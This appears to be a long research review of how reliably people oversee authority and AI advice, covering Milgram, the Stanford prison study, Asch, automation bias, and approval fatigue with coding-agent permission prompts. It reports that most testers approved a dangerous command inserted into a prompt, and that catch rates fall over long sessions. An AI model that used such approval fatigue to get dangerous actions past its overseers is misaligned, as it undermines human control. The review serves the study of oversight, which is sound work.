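Doubt might still explain why obedience differed so much between conditions, if some conditions were more convincing than others. Haslam and colleagues had no measure of belief, so they could not test this, but Milgram's figures allow a rough check. About 56% of the people who returned questionnaires had defied the experimenter. Combined with the percentages above, this means about 38% of the full believers obeyed, compared with about 52% of everyone else. If belief were the only thing that differed between conditions, obedience could range only from 38%, if everybody in a condition fully believed, to 52%, if nobody did, but it actually ranged from 2.5% to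 92.5%.

This check relies on people's own reports, and the true effect of doubt may be larger. But the details of the conditions also suggest that doubt doesn't explain every difference between them. When a second "teacher" pressed the switch, 37 of 40 participants went along to the end. They heard the same learner make the same protests as people who had to press it themselves, so there is no obvious reason why they would have found him less convincing. Doubt better explains other rows of the table. Someone holding the learner's hand on a metal plate sees his pain up close, and someone who has just watched two people walk out may take the screams more seriously. Even in those rows, doubt probably explains only part of the difference.

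People also obey when the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in Caspar's earlier studies, which included real shocks to another person. The shocks were tolerable and the other person had agreed to receive them, so the moral stakes were much lower than in Milgram's laboratory.

Russell makes a different reply, which is that the experiments did not depend on participants being certain about the shocks. Because of the wall, a sceptical participant could not know that the learner was unharmed, so carrying on meant risking another man's safety on a hunch. One participant in the condition with friends and relatives said he did not believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he did not then just finish, he answered, "I can't take that chance." I think Russell's reading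 is the right one for anyone interested in oversight, because a reviewer who signs a doubtful refusal is rarely sure that it will do harm.

### Personality, and a robot in charge

Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) asked whether personality explains why some people refuse in Milgram's experiment while others obey. They used a French version staged as a television game show, in which a presenter told contestants to shock another contestant. Eight months later, interviewers phoned 66 of the participants for what they described as an opinion poll and gave them a short personality questionnaire. People who scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness had given stronger shocks. Among women, those with a history of political protest tended to have given weaker shocks.

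The sample is small, and the participants described themselves after the experiment, when their behavior in it may have changed how they saw themselves. If the result is right, it should worry anyone who hires reviewers for being dutiful and pleasant to work with, because the disposition that makes someone read every page may also make them reluctant to defy whoever is in charge.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested obedience to a machine in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. A humanoid robot gave the orders to 20 participants, and a professor gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

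The experiment was too small to show whether people obey robots as much as they obey professors. With 20 people in each group, even if four fewer had obeyed the robot than the professor, the difference would not have been statistically significant. And because 90% obeyed the professor, there was little room for the robot to do better. The experiment does show that a robot can get most people to go up to 150 volts. But participants presumably understood that scientists had put the robot there, so some of its authority came from them.

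### The Stanford prison study

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo's team at Stanford University built a mock prison in a basement and randomly assigned about two dozen male students to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners became severely distressed, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He and his colleagues wrote that the guards' aggression "was emitted simply as a natural consequence of being in the uniform".

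Thibault Le Texier went through the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and published his findings in 2019. Staff had told the guards what results they hoped for and had given them rules and a daily routine, much of it taken from a mock prison that students had run a few months earlier. The guards thought they were helping to run the experiment and did not realise they were also its subjects. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes how staff coached the guards in details such as blindfolds and strip searches, and told them to create boredom, fear and a loss of privacy. In one recording, the student who acted as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher.

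Zimbardo replied that the team had never told guards to be cruel and had forbidden them to hit anyone. He and his colleague Craig Haney also pointed out in 2020 that guards who had received the same orientation behaved very differently from one another, and that some stayed kind throughout. This is true, but it also damages the original conclusion that a uniform naturally produces aggression, because that conclusion doesn't explain the kind guards. The study also had no comparison group of uncoached guards, so researchers can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instructions.

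The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher came closest to supplying that group. In 2001 they ran a mock prison for the BBC and did not tell the guards how to behave. Their participants "did not conform automatically to their assigned role", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Rethinking the Classic ‘Obedience’ Studies*. The guards were uneasy about their power, the prisoners united against them, and the two groups set up a commune. Lönnqvist rightly presents this as a counterexample to Zimbardo, but the commune later began to fail, and some participants planned a much harsher regime before the researchers stopped the study. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that tyranny depends on people identifying with leaders who present cruelty as virtue. Zimbardo objected that people behave differently when they know they are on television. With 15 participants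 and one prison, the BBC study can't support a general theory either.

Zimbardo's study may also have attracted a particular kind of volunteer. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland advertised for volunteers at several universities, using Zimbardo's original wording in some advertisements and leaving out the words "of prison life" in others. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. This could explain why Zimbardo's volunteers as a group were readier for cruelty than another two dozen students would have been, but not why guards behaved differently from prisoners, because the roles were assigned at random. A job that consists of refusing claims may also attract a particular kind of person, before the setting has any effect on them.

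Of the experiments in this section, I trust this one least as evidence about settings. At most, it suggests that some people become harsh when the people running the place ask them to, which Milgram had shown with better controls.

### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested pressure from peers rather than from an authority figure. Each participant sat with six to eight people who worked for Asch and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On most trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Asch's 123 participants went along with it on 36.8% of those trials, although people almost never make such mistakes alone.

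Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Switzerland with 202 usable participants, mostly students. On the six of ten trials where the group gave a wrong answer, participants repeated it 33% of the time. An earlier review of 44 close replications found an average of 25%. The effect is therefore well established, although textbooks tend to exaggerate it. Lönnqvist notes that when the group was wrong, about two-thirds of the answers from Asch's participants were still independent, and that some participants never conformed.

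Franzen and Mader also paid half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which lowered the error rate to 25%. The improvement was modest and the sum very small, and nobody knows what a larger payment would do. Earlier results on payment are mixed. In a 1996 experiment, Robert Baron and colleagues asked participants to identify people they had seen. A reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The increase makes some sense, because a person who badly wants the right answer and cannot work it out has more reason to copy people who seem sure. However, the experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions.

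Participants also conformed in their political opinions. The share who agreed that trade unions should have more power was 72% when the rest of the group said so and 29% when the group said the opposite. Across five political questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Most of these students probably had no strong views on the employers' association, so the gap might be smaller for opinions people care about.

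Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness clearly predicted who resisted the group. However, they measured each of the five traits with just two questions, and scales that short are noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. The study gives good evidence that group pressure works, but rather weak evidence that personality does not matter.

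### Hurried seminarians and hungry judges

Reviewers with a backlog work under time pressure, and a famous experiment tested how time pressure affects people's willingness to help a stranger. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a talk in another building. Half were to speak about the Good Samaritan, the Bible story of a traveller who stops to help a stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late.

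The study was too small to support the claim, made in many accounts, that thinking about the parable made no difference. Of the students whose topic was the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. A gap that large could be real even though it was not statistically significant in a sample of 40. The sample was also too small to rule out a link between the students' type of religious belief and whether they stopped, although the study found none.

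Batson and colleagues ran a follow-up in 1978, again with 40 students. They varied whether the student was late and how badly the researcher needed him to turn up. Late students usually still stopped to help if the appointment was unimportant, but seldom did if it was important. This suggests that hurry stops people from helping mainly when someone else is counting on them to be on time, as when a reviewer knows patients are waiting for letters. But both experiments were small, came from overlapping teams and measured helping a stranger. I would treat the direction of the effect as likely and ignore the exact percentages.

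The evidence about judges looks stronger at first because it comes from real decisions. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% once the judges had eaten. Many people took this as proof that tired or hungry decision-makers choose the easy answer.

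That same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often at any time of day, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after controlling for legal representation.

In 2016, Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings before meals, even if hunger had no effect on judges. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can see from the file that the next case will need ten, he may take his break early. The long case then moves to the start of the next session, so the last case before lunch is always a short one, and short cases are mostly refusals. A 2023 study of about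 half a million criminal cases in India and Pakistan also found that Muslim judges acquitted more people, not fewer, when the Ramadan fast was longer.

Hunger and fatigue may well affect judges, but we can't tell from the Israeli data how much. Similarly, if an overseer's log shows more approvals late in the day, the overseer may have been tired, or she may have left the easy files until last.

### How well trait research replicates

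Personality research has replicated better than social psychology, although its critics could once point to experiments on social pressure as the solid part of psychology. In 2019 Christopher Soto published repeat tests of 78 reported links between personality traits and life outcomes, such as the link between conscientiousness and job performance. He set out his methods in advance and typically used samples of about 1,500 people. About 87% of the tests found a significant link in the expected direction, and the links were on average 77% as strong as in the original studies. When a large group of researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments and other studies in 2015, 36% succeeded, and for social psychology the figure was about a quarter.

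The comparison is biased in favor of trait research because Soto took his links from a review of findings that other researchers had already built on. The 2015 project drew on recent articles in three journals, where a surprising result may have appeared for the first time. Milgram's and Asch's main findings would also have done well in a test restricted to established results.

Soto's participants also mostly reported both their own traits and their own outcomes. Someone who likes to think well of herself may describe herself as conscientious and good at her job, and the two answers will then correlate even if her manager would agree with neither. The finding that traits correlate with how people say their lives have turned out is reliable, but it gives employers little help in choosing an overseer.

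### What carries over to approving a machine's advice

The learner in Milgram's experiments loudly told participants that something was wrong, so their difficulty was in acting on the problem, not noticing it. The experiments are therefore relevant to the reviewer who reads the letter on page forty and signs anyway, and to the adviser whose manager forbids changes. They have almost no bearing on a reviewer who never finds the letter or cannot understand it.

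The experimenter was also in the room. When he left and could only be reached by phone, obedience fell to 9 in 40. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 55% of participants obeyed in the conditions where stopping meant confronting him, and 11% where it did not. A reviewer who rejects software's advice on a screen need not offend anyone, so this part of the pressure should be much weaker for her, unless her employer makes her phone a supervisor to justify each rejection.

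Another difference is that most AI systems give advice, whereas Milgram's experimenter gave instructions. People rarely went to 450 volts when nobody told them to, but advice may not be safer than an order. A polite request from someone who seems to know best can be enough to make people comply. Grzyb and Dolinski note that the experimenter's first three prompts, which were worded more like requests, usually worked, while the fourth, the only outright order, always led to refusal. This doesn't show that orders are less effective than requests, since only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth prompt.

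In other respects a reviewer's position is worse than that of Milgram's participants. She never meets the patient, and obedience in the experiments rose steadily as the learner became more remote. Software also drafts the refusal before it reaches her, and an office sends it out afterward. The nearest equivalent is the condition in which somebody else pressed the switch, where 37 of 40 participants went along. The match is imperfect because the refusal needs her signature, so she may feel more responsible for it than a participant who only read out questions.

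Asch's experiments transfer less well to AI oversight. His participants had to contradict a roomful of people out loud, while a reviewer usually disagrees with one program in private, so she will be less afraid of looking foolish in front of others. She may still suspect that a source which is usually right has seen something she missed, but Asch's experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of that suspicion.

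In Milgram's experiments, each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step routine that included reading the question and telling the learner the right answer. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings of the sessions. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that obedient participants broke the routine in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who later refused had broken it in 30.6% of theirs. Obedient participants often read the next question over the learner's screams, so he could not have heard it, but they always pressed the switch. It is unclear from the tapes whether they did this because of stress, forgetfulness or a wish not to listen. A reviewer under pressure could similarly skip the file and still sign, because the signature is the only step the system requires.

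A reviewer would also do her job for months, whereas Milgram's participants came once, for about an hour, and did not have to face the experimenter the next day. They had no reputation at work to protect and had not already seen a long run of harmless cases. A reviewer who objects has to return the next day to the same manager and a longer queue, and 98 of her next 100 files may be sound. An hour-long experiment cannot measure how these pressures at work, or a long run of sound files, would affect what she does.

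## How far does the setting change what overseers approve?

A coding agent can make a long run of harmless requests in one afternoon, a condition that Milgram's laboratory lacked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people catch a dangerous request under those conditions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

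### A catch rate of 13.6%

The commands were not especially hard to recognise. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to put in the user's place, blocked 89% of them, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. The classifier may have done better partly because it blocks more commands of every kind, since Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless ones it would have stopped in the same sessions. Even so, most of the testers who approved the harmful commands probably had enough information on their screens to recognise them.

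It is less certain that the testers would have done the same at work. The vendor had built the coding environment for the study, so destructive commands threatened no real files, and some testers may have approved them for that reason. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made testers more cautious. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because its article argues for replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval make people careless, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

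Every tester also worked under the same arrangement, so there is no comparison group with fewer or better prompts. The closest comparison is within sessions, where testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue probably explains part of this drop, since people also pay less attention to security warnings they have seen many times. But nobody assigned the number of prompts each tester saw, and careful testers may have read more slowly and reached fewer of them. Suppose careful testers catch half of all dangerous commands and hasty ones catch none. If 34% of the people who meet the command early are careful, but only 10% of those who meet it after 50 prompts are, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% even if nobody becomes less attentive. To measure the effect of fatigue, the vendor would have had to give everyone sessions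 of the same length and randomly place the dangerous prompt early or late.

It is also unclear what changed in the testers, if anything did. Calculating their sensitivity (d') requires a false rejection rate, and Anthropic gives none. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts throughout, which is roughly what ordinary users do, their d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so by the end they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. But if their d' stayed at 0.9 and they became more willing to approve, they would have been rejecting about 0.5% of harmless prompts by the end. A count of the harmless prompts that testers rejected would distinguish these two cases.

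The experiment also cannot separate careful testers from careless ones, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The result could have come from 143 testers who would have refused every such command and 910 who would have refused none, or from 1,053 testers who each had the same 13.6% chance of noticing.

### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people click through prompts and scrutinise plans. They may well do so, but prompts and plans also differ in how often they should be rejected. A competent plan can still not be what the user wanted. If 2% of prompts and 33% of plans should be rejected, perfectly attentive users would reject them at close to the actual rates.

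A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to Anthropic's reading. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. So someone who reviews finished code carefully can still be careless about approving the commands that produce it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. That could be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

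Wu and colleagues also found that how much autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Some of this variation may come from differences in developers' employers, projects and tools rather than their personalities. Wu and colleagues surveyed each developer only once, so they could not separate these influences.

Many users have turned off some permission prompts, so their carefulness makes no difference to the commands that run without asking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables every prompt, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allowed certain commands without asking.

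### Do reviewers relax as they gain experience?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to software) from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

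This study was observational, and the agents received updates during the seven months, so reviewers may have approved more because the code got better. Yu and colleagues reply that approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, which counts against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. They also reply that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, not with the date, whereas better agents should have raised it for everyone at the same time. The second reply is more useful, but a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate statistically.

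Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, with a correlation of −.56. But the same correlation would appear if the code had improved, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change has a reason to approve it and nothing to comment on. Reviews also began to arrive later, a median of 13.5 hours after the request instead of 3.9, which suggests a growing queue but is little evidence of how long anyone spent reading. Moreover, 28% of the reviewers became less approving. Without a measure of how many of the approved changes were faulty, we can't tell whether the reviewers got worse.

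### Paying people to be right

Experiments on incentives provide firmer evidence because researchers can assign payment at random. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

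The other three experiments also assigned stakes at random. Participants with stakes earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
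| Study 3, with reminders of the stakes | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4, with automatic advice | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

*Each cell gives the rate without stakes, then with stakes.*

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments found that it did. Stakes raised the rate of declining by at most nine percentage points, with or without AI, while the presence of AI lowered it by 16 to 34. But stakes made people less dependent on bad advice. They asked for the advice less often when they had the choice, and they gave more correct answers in all three experiments.

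Participants still relied on the AI far more than was good for them. Under this payment rule, answering a question makes sense only if you are more than 50% sure of the answer. In Study 2, participants with AI and stakes got 17% of questions right and declined 2%, which leaves about 81% wrong. They lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, so declining all six would have left them 38 cents better off.

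These results cannot show whether stakes improved sensitivity, because the advice was almost always wrong. A participant who became suspicious of all advice would have looked as discerning as one who learned to spot errors. Participants also had little besides their memory of a film to check the advice against, unlike a reviewer who has the patient's letter in the file.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, solved both problems. They used puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong but a little thought gives the right one, and they randomly varied whether the AI assistant answered each puzzle correctly. In one experiment, they also randomly assigned some of the 450 participants to receive 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and to learn immediately whether each answer was right.

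Among participants who consulted the assistant, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%). If we treat these as catch rates and false rejection rates, d' rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the decision threshold moved only from 1.0 to 0.8. Participants became much better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a setting can change sensitivity.

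The figures are approximate, because they pool different people and puzzles and leave out anyone who did not consult the assistant. The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so it is unclear which had more effect. And the assistant was wrong about half the time, which gave participants frequent reasons to distrust it. A Medicare reviewer with ninety files a day, 2% of them with harmful recommendations, would see fewer than two harmful recommendations a day and might never learn which ones. Even with pay and feedback, participants followed the assistant's wrong answers more often than not. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* quotes Shaw's caution that experiments like these are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

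### Deadlines and competing tasks

Practitioners often blame deadlines for careless approvals, as those in *Let the Agent Do It?* did. People have some insight into why they skip a task, but it is also more comfortable to blame a deadline than to admit carelessness.

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by randomly giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. The limit did not make people follow more wrong advice. Those who consulted the assistant accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without. But the limit did seem to make them reject more correct answers, 32.6% instead of 19.7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that d' fell from about 0.2 to slightly below zero, so people under pressure could not tell good advice from bad.

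However, the effect of time pressure did not differ by a statistically significant amount between right and wrong advice. Shaw and Nave also scored anyone who ran out of time as incorrect, so some people who seemed to reject the advice may not have finished typing. The time limit clearly reduced accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without AI and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. In a pooled analysis of all their experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points lower than without time pressure. For a reviewer, that would mean sensing that a refusal is wrong but lacking the time to work out why.

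Having several tasks at once may matter more than having little time for one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was equally reliable throughout detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. When monitoring the system was the only task, people detected failures very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

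This partly conflicts with Gaube and colleagues' view that people are poor at sustained passive monitoring. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and people who monitor well for that long may not do so for a whole shift. The experiment is better evidence against giving overseers other work that needs constant attention. A developer who writes one part of a program while approving an agent's commands on another is in much the same position as the pilots in the simulator.

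### When the AI is usually right

Overestimating the machine does not fully explain why people relax, although Parasuraman and colleagues' result might suggest that it does. In Skitka's later flight simulator study, students believed that their automated aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. So telling overseers that a system makes mistakes may not be enough, since people can know this and still stop looking.

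Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how an AI's quality affects its users' effort with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. He randomly assigned them a better or worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, accepted its recommendations more automatically and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

A better AI can lead to fewer harmful approvals even if it makes overseers careless. Suppose an AI makes 40 harmful recommendations in 1,000 files and its overseers catch 60% of them, so 16 get through. A better AI makes only ten, but the overseers relax and catch 30%, so seven get through. The organisation is safer overall, although its overseers' catch rate has halved. But the loss of attention can sometimes outweigh the gain in quality, as it did with Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

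Rarity alone can also make people miss more of what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of this increase to a change in the decision threshold, with little loss of sensitivity. So an overseer could miss a large share of an AI's errors simply because the AI seldom errs, even without fatigue or haste.

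### Holding people accountable

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used two groups of people to test whether telling people they would have to answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer automation errors than people who were not.

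Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but when the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable performed better.

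Pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to the pressure on them. If so, added accountability could help in an office where nobody checks approvals but make no difference where everybody already does. The finding about felt accountability could reflect the pilots' disposition, but the researchers did not predict it, and pilots who had flown well may have been more willing to say that they felt responsible.

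The effect of accountability also depends on what people are held accountable for. Skitka's team found that holding people accountable for accuracy helped, and the incentives in the 2026 experiments also rewarded accuracy. The Polish job-centre managers who discouraged changes to the algorithm's results instead held staff accountable for disagreeing with it. None of these studies tested what happens when an employer penalises delay and never hears about missed harms.

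### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Most of these experiments used tasks with a correct answer that a careful person could find. Discrimination is harder to catch, because a single decision to hire a man instead of a woman may be sound, and the bias appears only across many decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

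Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers had 460 professionals decide alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

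The warning made no detectable difference, as professionals followed the generic AI just as much as the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with or without an AI.

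Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, accepted about four in five wrong answers. But those participants had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle, whereas the professionals were making a judgment at work and received grades they hadn't requested. Some of the professionals Gaudeul's team interviewed also doubted that an AI could rate an interview.

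EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, but the professionals had little reason to prevent discrimination in this setting. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI completely, and nobody paid them for treating men and women alike. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment did not test whether they would have rejected the generic AI's advice if their employer had rewarded fairness.

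### How the effects compare

Converting the results into correlations puts them on one scale. The figures are rough, for the same reasons as those from the prescribing experiment.

| Feature of the setting | Assigned by researchers? | Change in behaviour | r | Sensitivity or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice available (Marcoccia and colleagues, first two experiments) | Yes, at random | Declined to answer: 36% → 6%; 44% → 3% | .37; .48 | Readier to answer; sensitivity unknown |
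| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Yes, at random | Rejected wrong advice: 20% → 42% | .24 | Mainly sensitivity |
| Stakes (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Yes, at random | Correct despite wrong advice: up 5 to 7 points | .07 to .11 | Unknown |
| 30-second limit (Shaw and Nave) | Yes, at random | Rejected wrong advice: 25% → 28% | .03 | Perhaps lower sensitivity |
| 50 or more earlier prompts (Anthropic) | No | Caught dangerous command: 17% → 5% | .19 | Unknown |
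| Experience with AI code (Yu and colleagues) | No | Approved: 30% → 37% | .07 | Unknown |
| Fair or discriminatory AI (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Yes | No detectable difference in following | – | No sign of telling them apart |
| Accountability of pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | Yes | No significant difference | – | Unknown |

Pay combined with feedback had an effect about as large as the average in social psychology, and stakes alone had a smaller one. The tasks and payments also differed, so this does not prove that feedback matters more than money. AI advice had the largest effect, but an organisation that wants AI recommendations cannot avoid that effect by withholding them.

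As with the invented offices earlier, a small correlation can accompany a serious loss. The drop from 17% to 5% gives an r of only .19, but it removes more than two-thirds of the protection that people provided. The time limit's r of .03 is also misleading, because it leaves out the right answers that people rejected under pressure. The pilots' null result would be easier to interpret with an estimate of how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

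Only Shaw and Nave's experiments show how people treated both right and wrong advice in enough detail to calculate d' and the threshold. An employer could fill part of this gap by randomly giving some reviewers a smaller backlog and counting how many harmful recommendations each group catches and how many sound ones it rejects.

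## Do some people oversee AI better than others?

Some reviewers would catch more harmful recommendations than others even if their employer gave them all the same backlog. How the employer should respond to a difference in their results depends on whether the reviewers really differ or some just got easier files, whether the differences last, and whether anything the employer could learn before hiring someone predicts them. If the differences last but nothing known before hiring predicts them, the employer can give the best reviewers the most dangerous files after watching them work, but can't identify those reviewers from their applications.

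### Experience and wrong advice

Most employers would look at experience first. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories by how suspicious they look, and in this experiment a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

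| Radiologists | Rated correctly with correct advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Whether the advice was right affected radiologists' accuracy more than their experience did. When the advice was wrong rather than right, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate and very experienced ones were 36 points less accurate. Very experienced radiologists were more accurate than inexperienced ones by 26 points when the advice was wrong and by two points when it was right. These differences correspond roughly to correlations of .60 and .38 for the advice, and .28 and .03 for experience.

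So experience helped almost only when the AI made an error for the overseer to catch. A hospital could easily miss this in its ordinary records. If 2% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists would rate 79% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 81%, and the hospital might decide that experience wasn't worth a higher salary.

However, only five of the radiologists were very experienced. No radiologist read the mammograms without advice, so they might have made some of the errors anyway. The experiment also shows little about differences between individuals with similar experience. Inexperienced radiologists' scores under wrong advice had a standard deviation of 14 points, but each received only 12 wrong suggestions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points.

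Feiyang Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2024 study of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, but years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Whether the AI was wrong did affect how well radiologists performed with it.

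The two results can be reconciled. Yu's team measured how AI changed a radiologist's overall performance, including all the cases where the AI was right, and Dratsch's figures show how thoroughly such an average can hide the benefit of experience. Yu's study also had a sample five times as large, and it is the better guide for an employer considering hiring by years of experience. Research on hiring in general supports the same conclusion. In 2019 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled studies of many occupations and found that experience before hiring correlated at only about .06 with later job performance.

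### Experts who check an agent's work

Years of service are a crude measure of what someone knows. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) looked at expertise in the task itself. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes with a coding agent on a hiring test for data scientists. The professionals had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left. They were told about this gap in the instructions.

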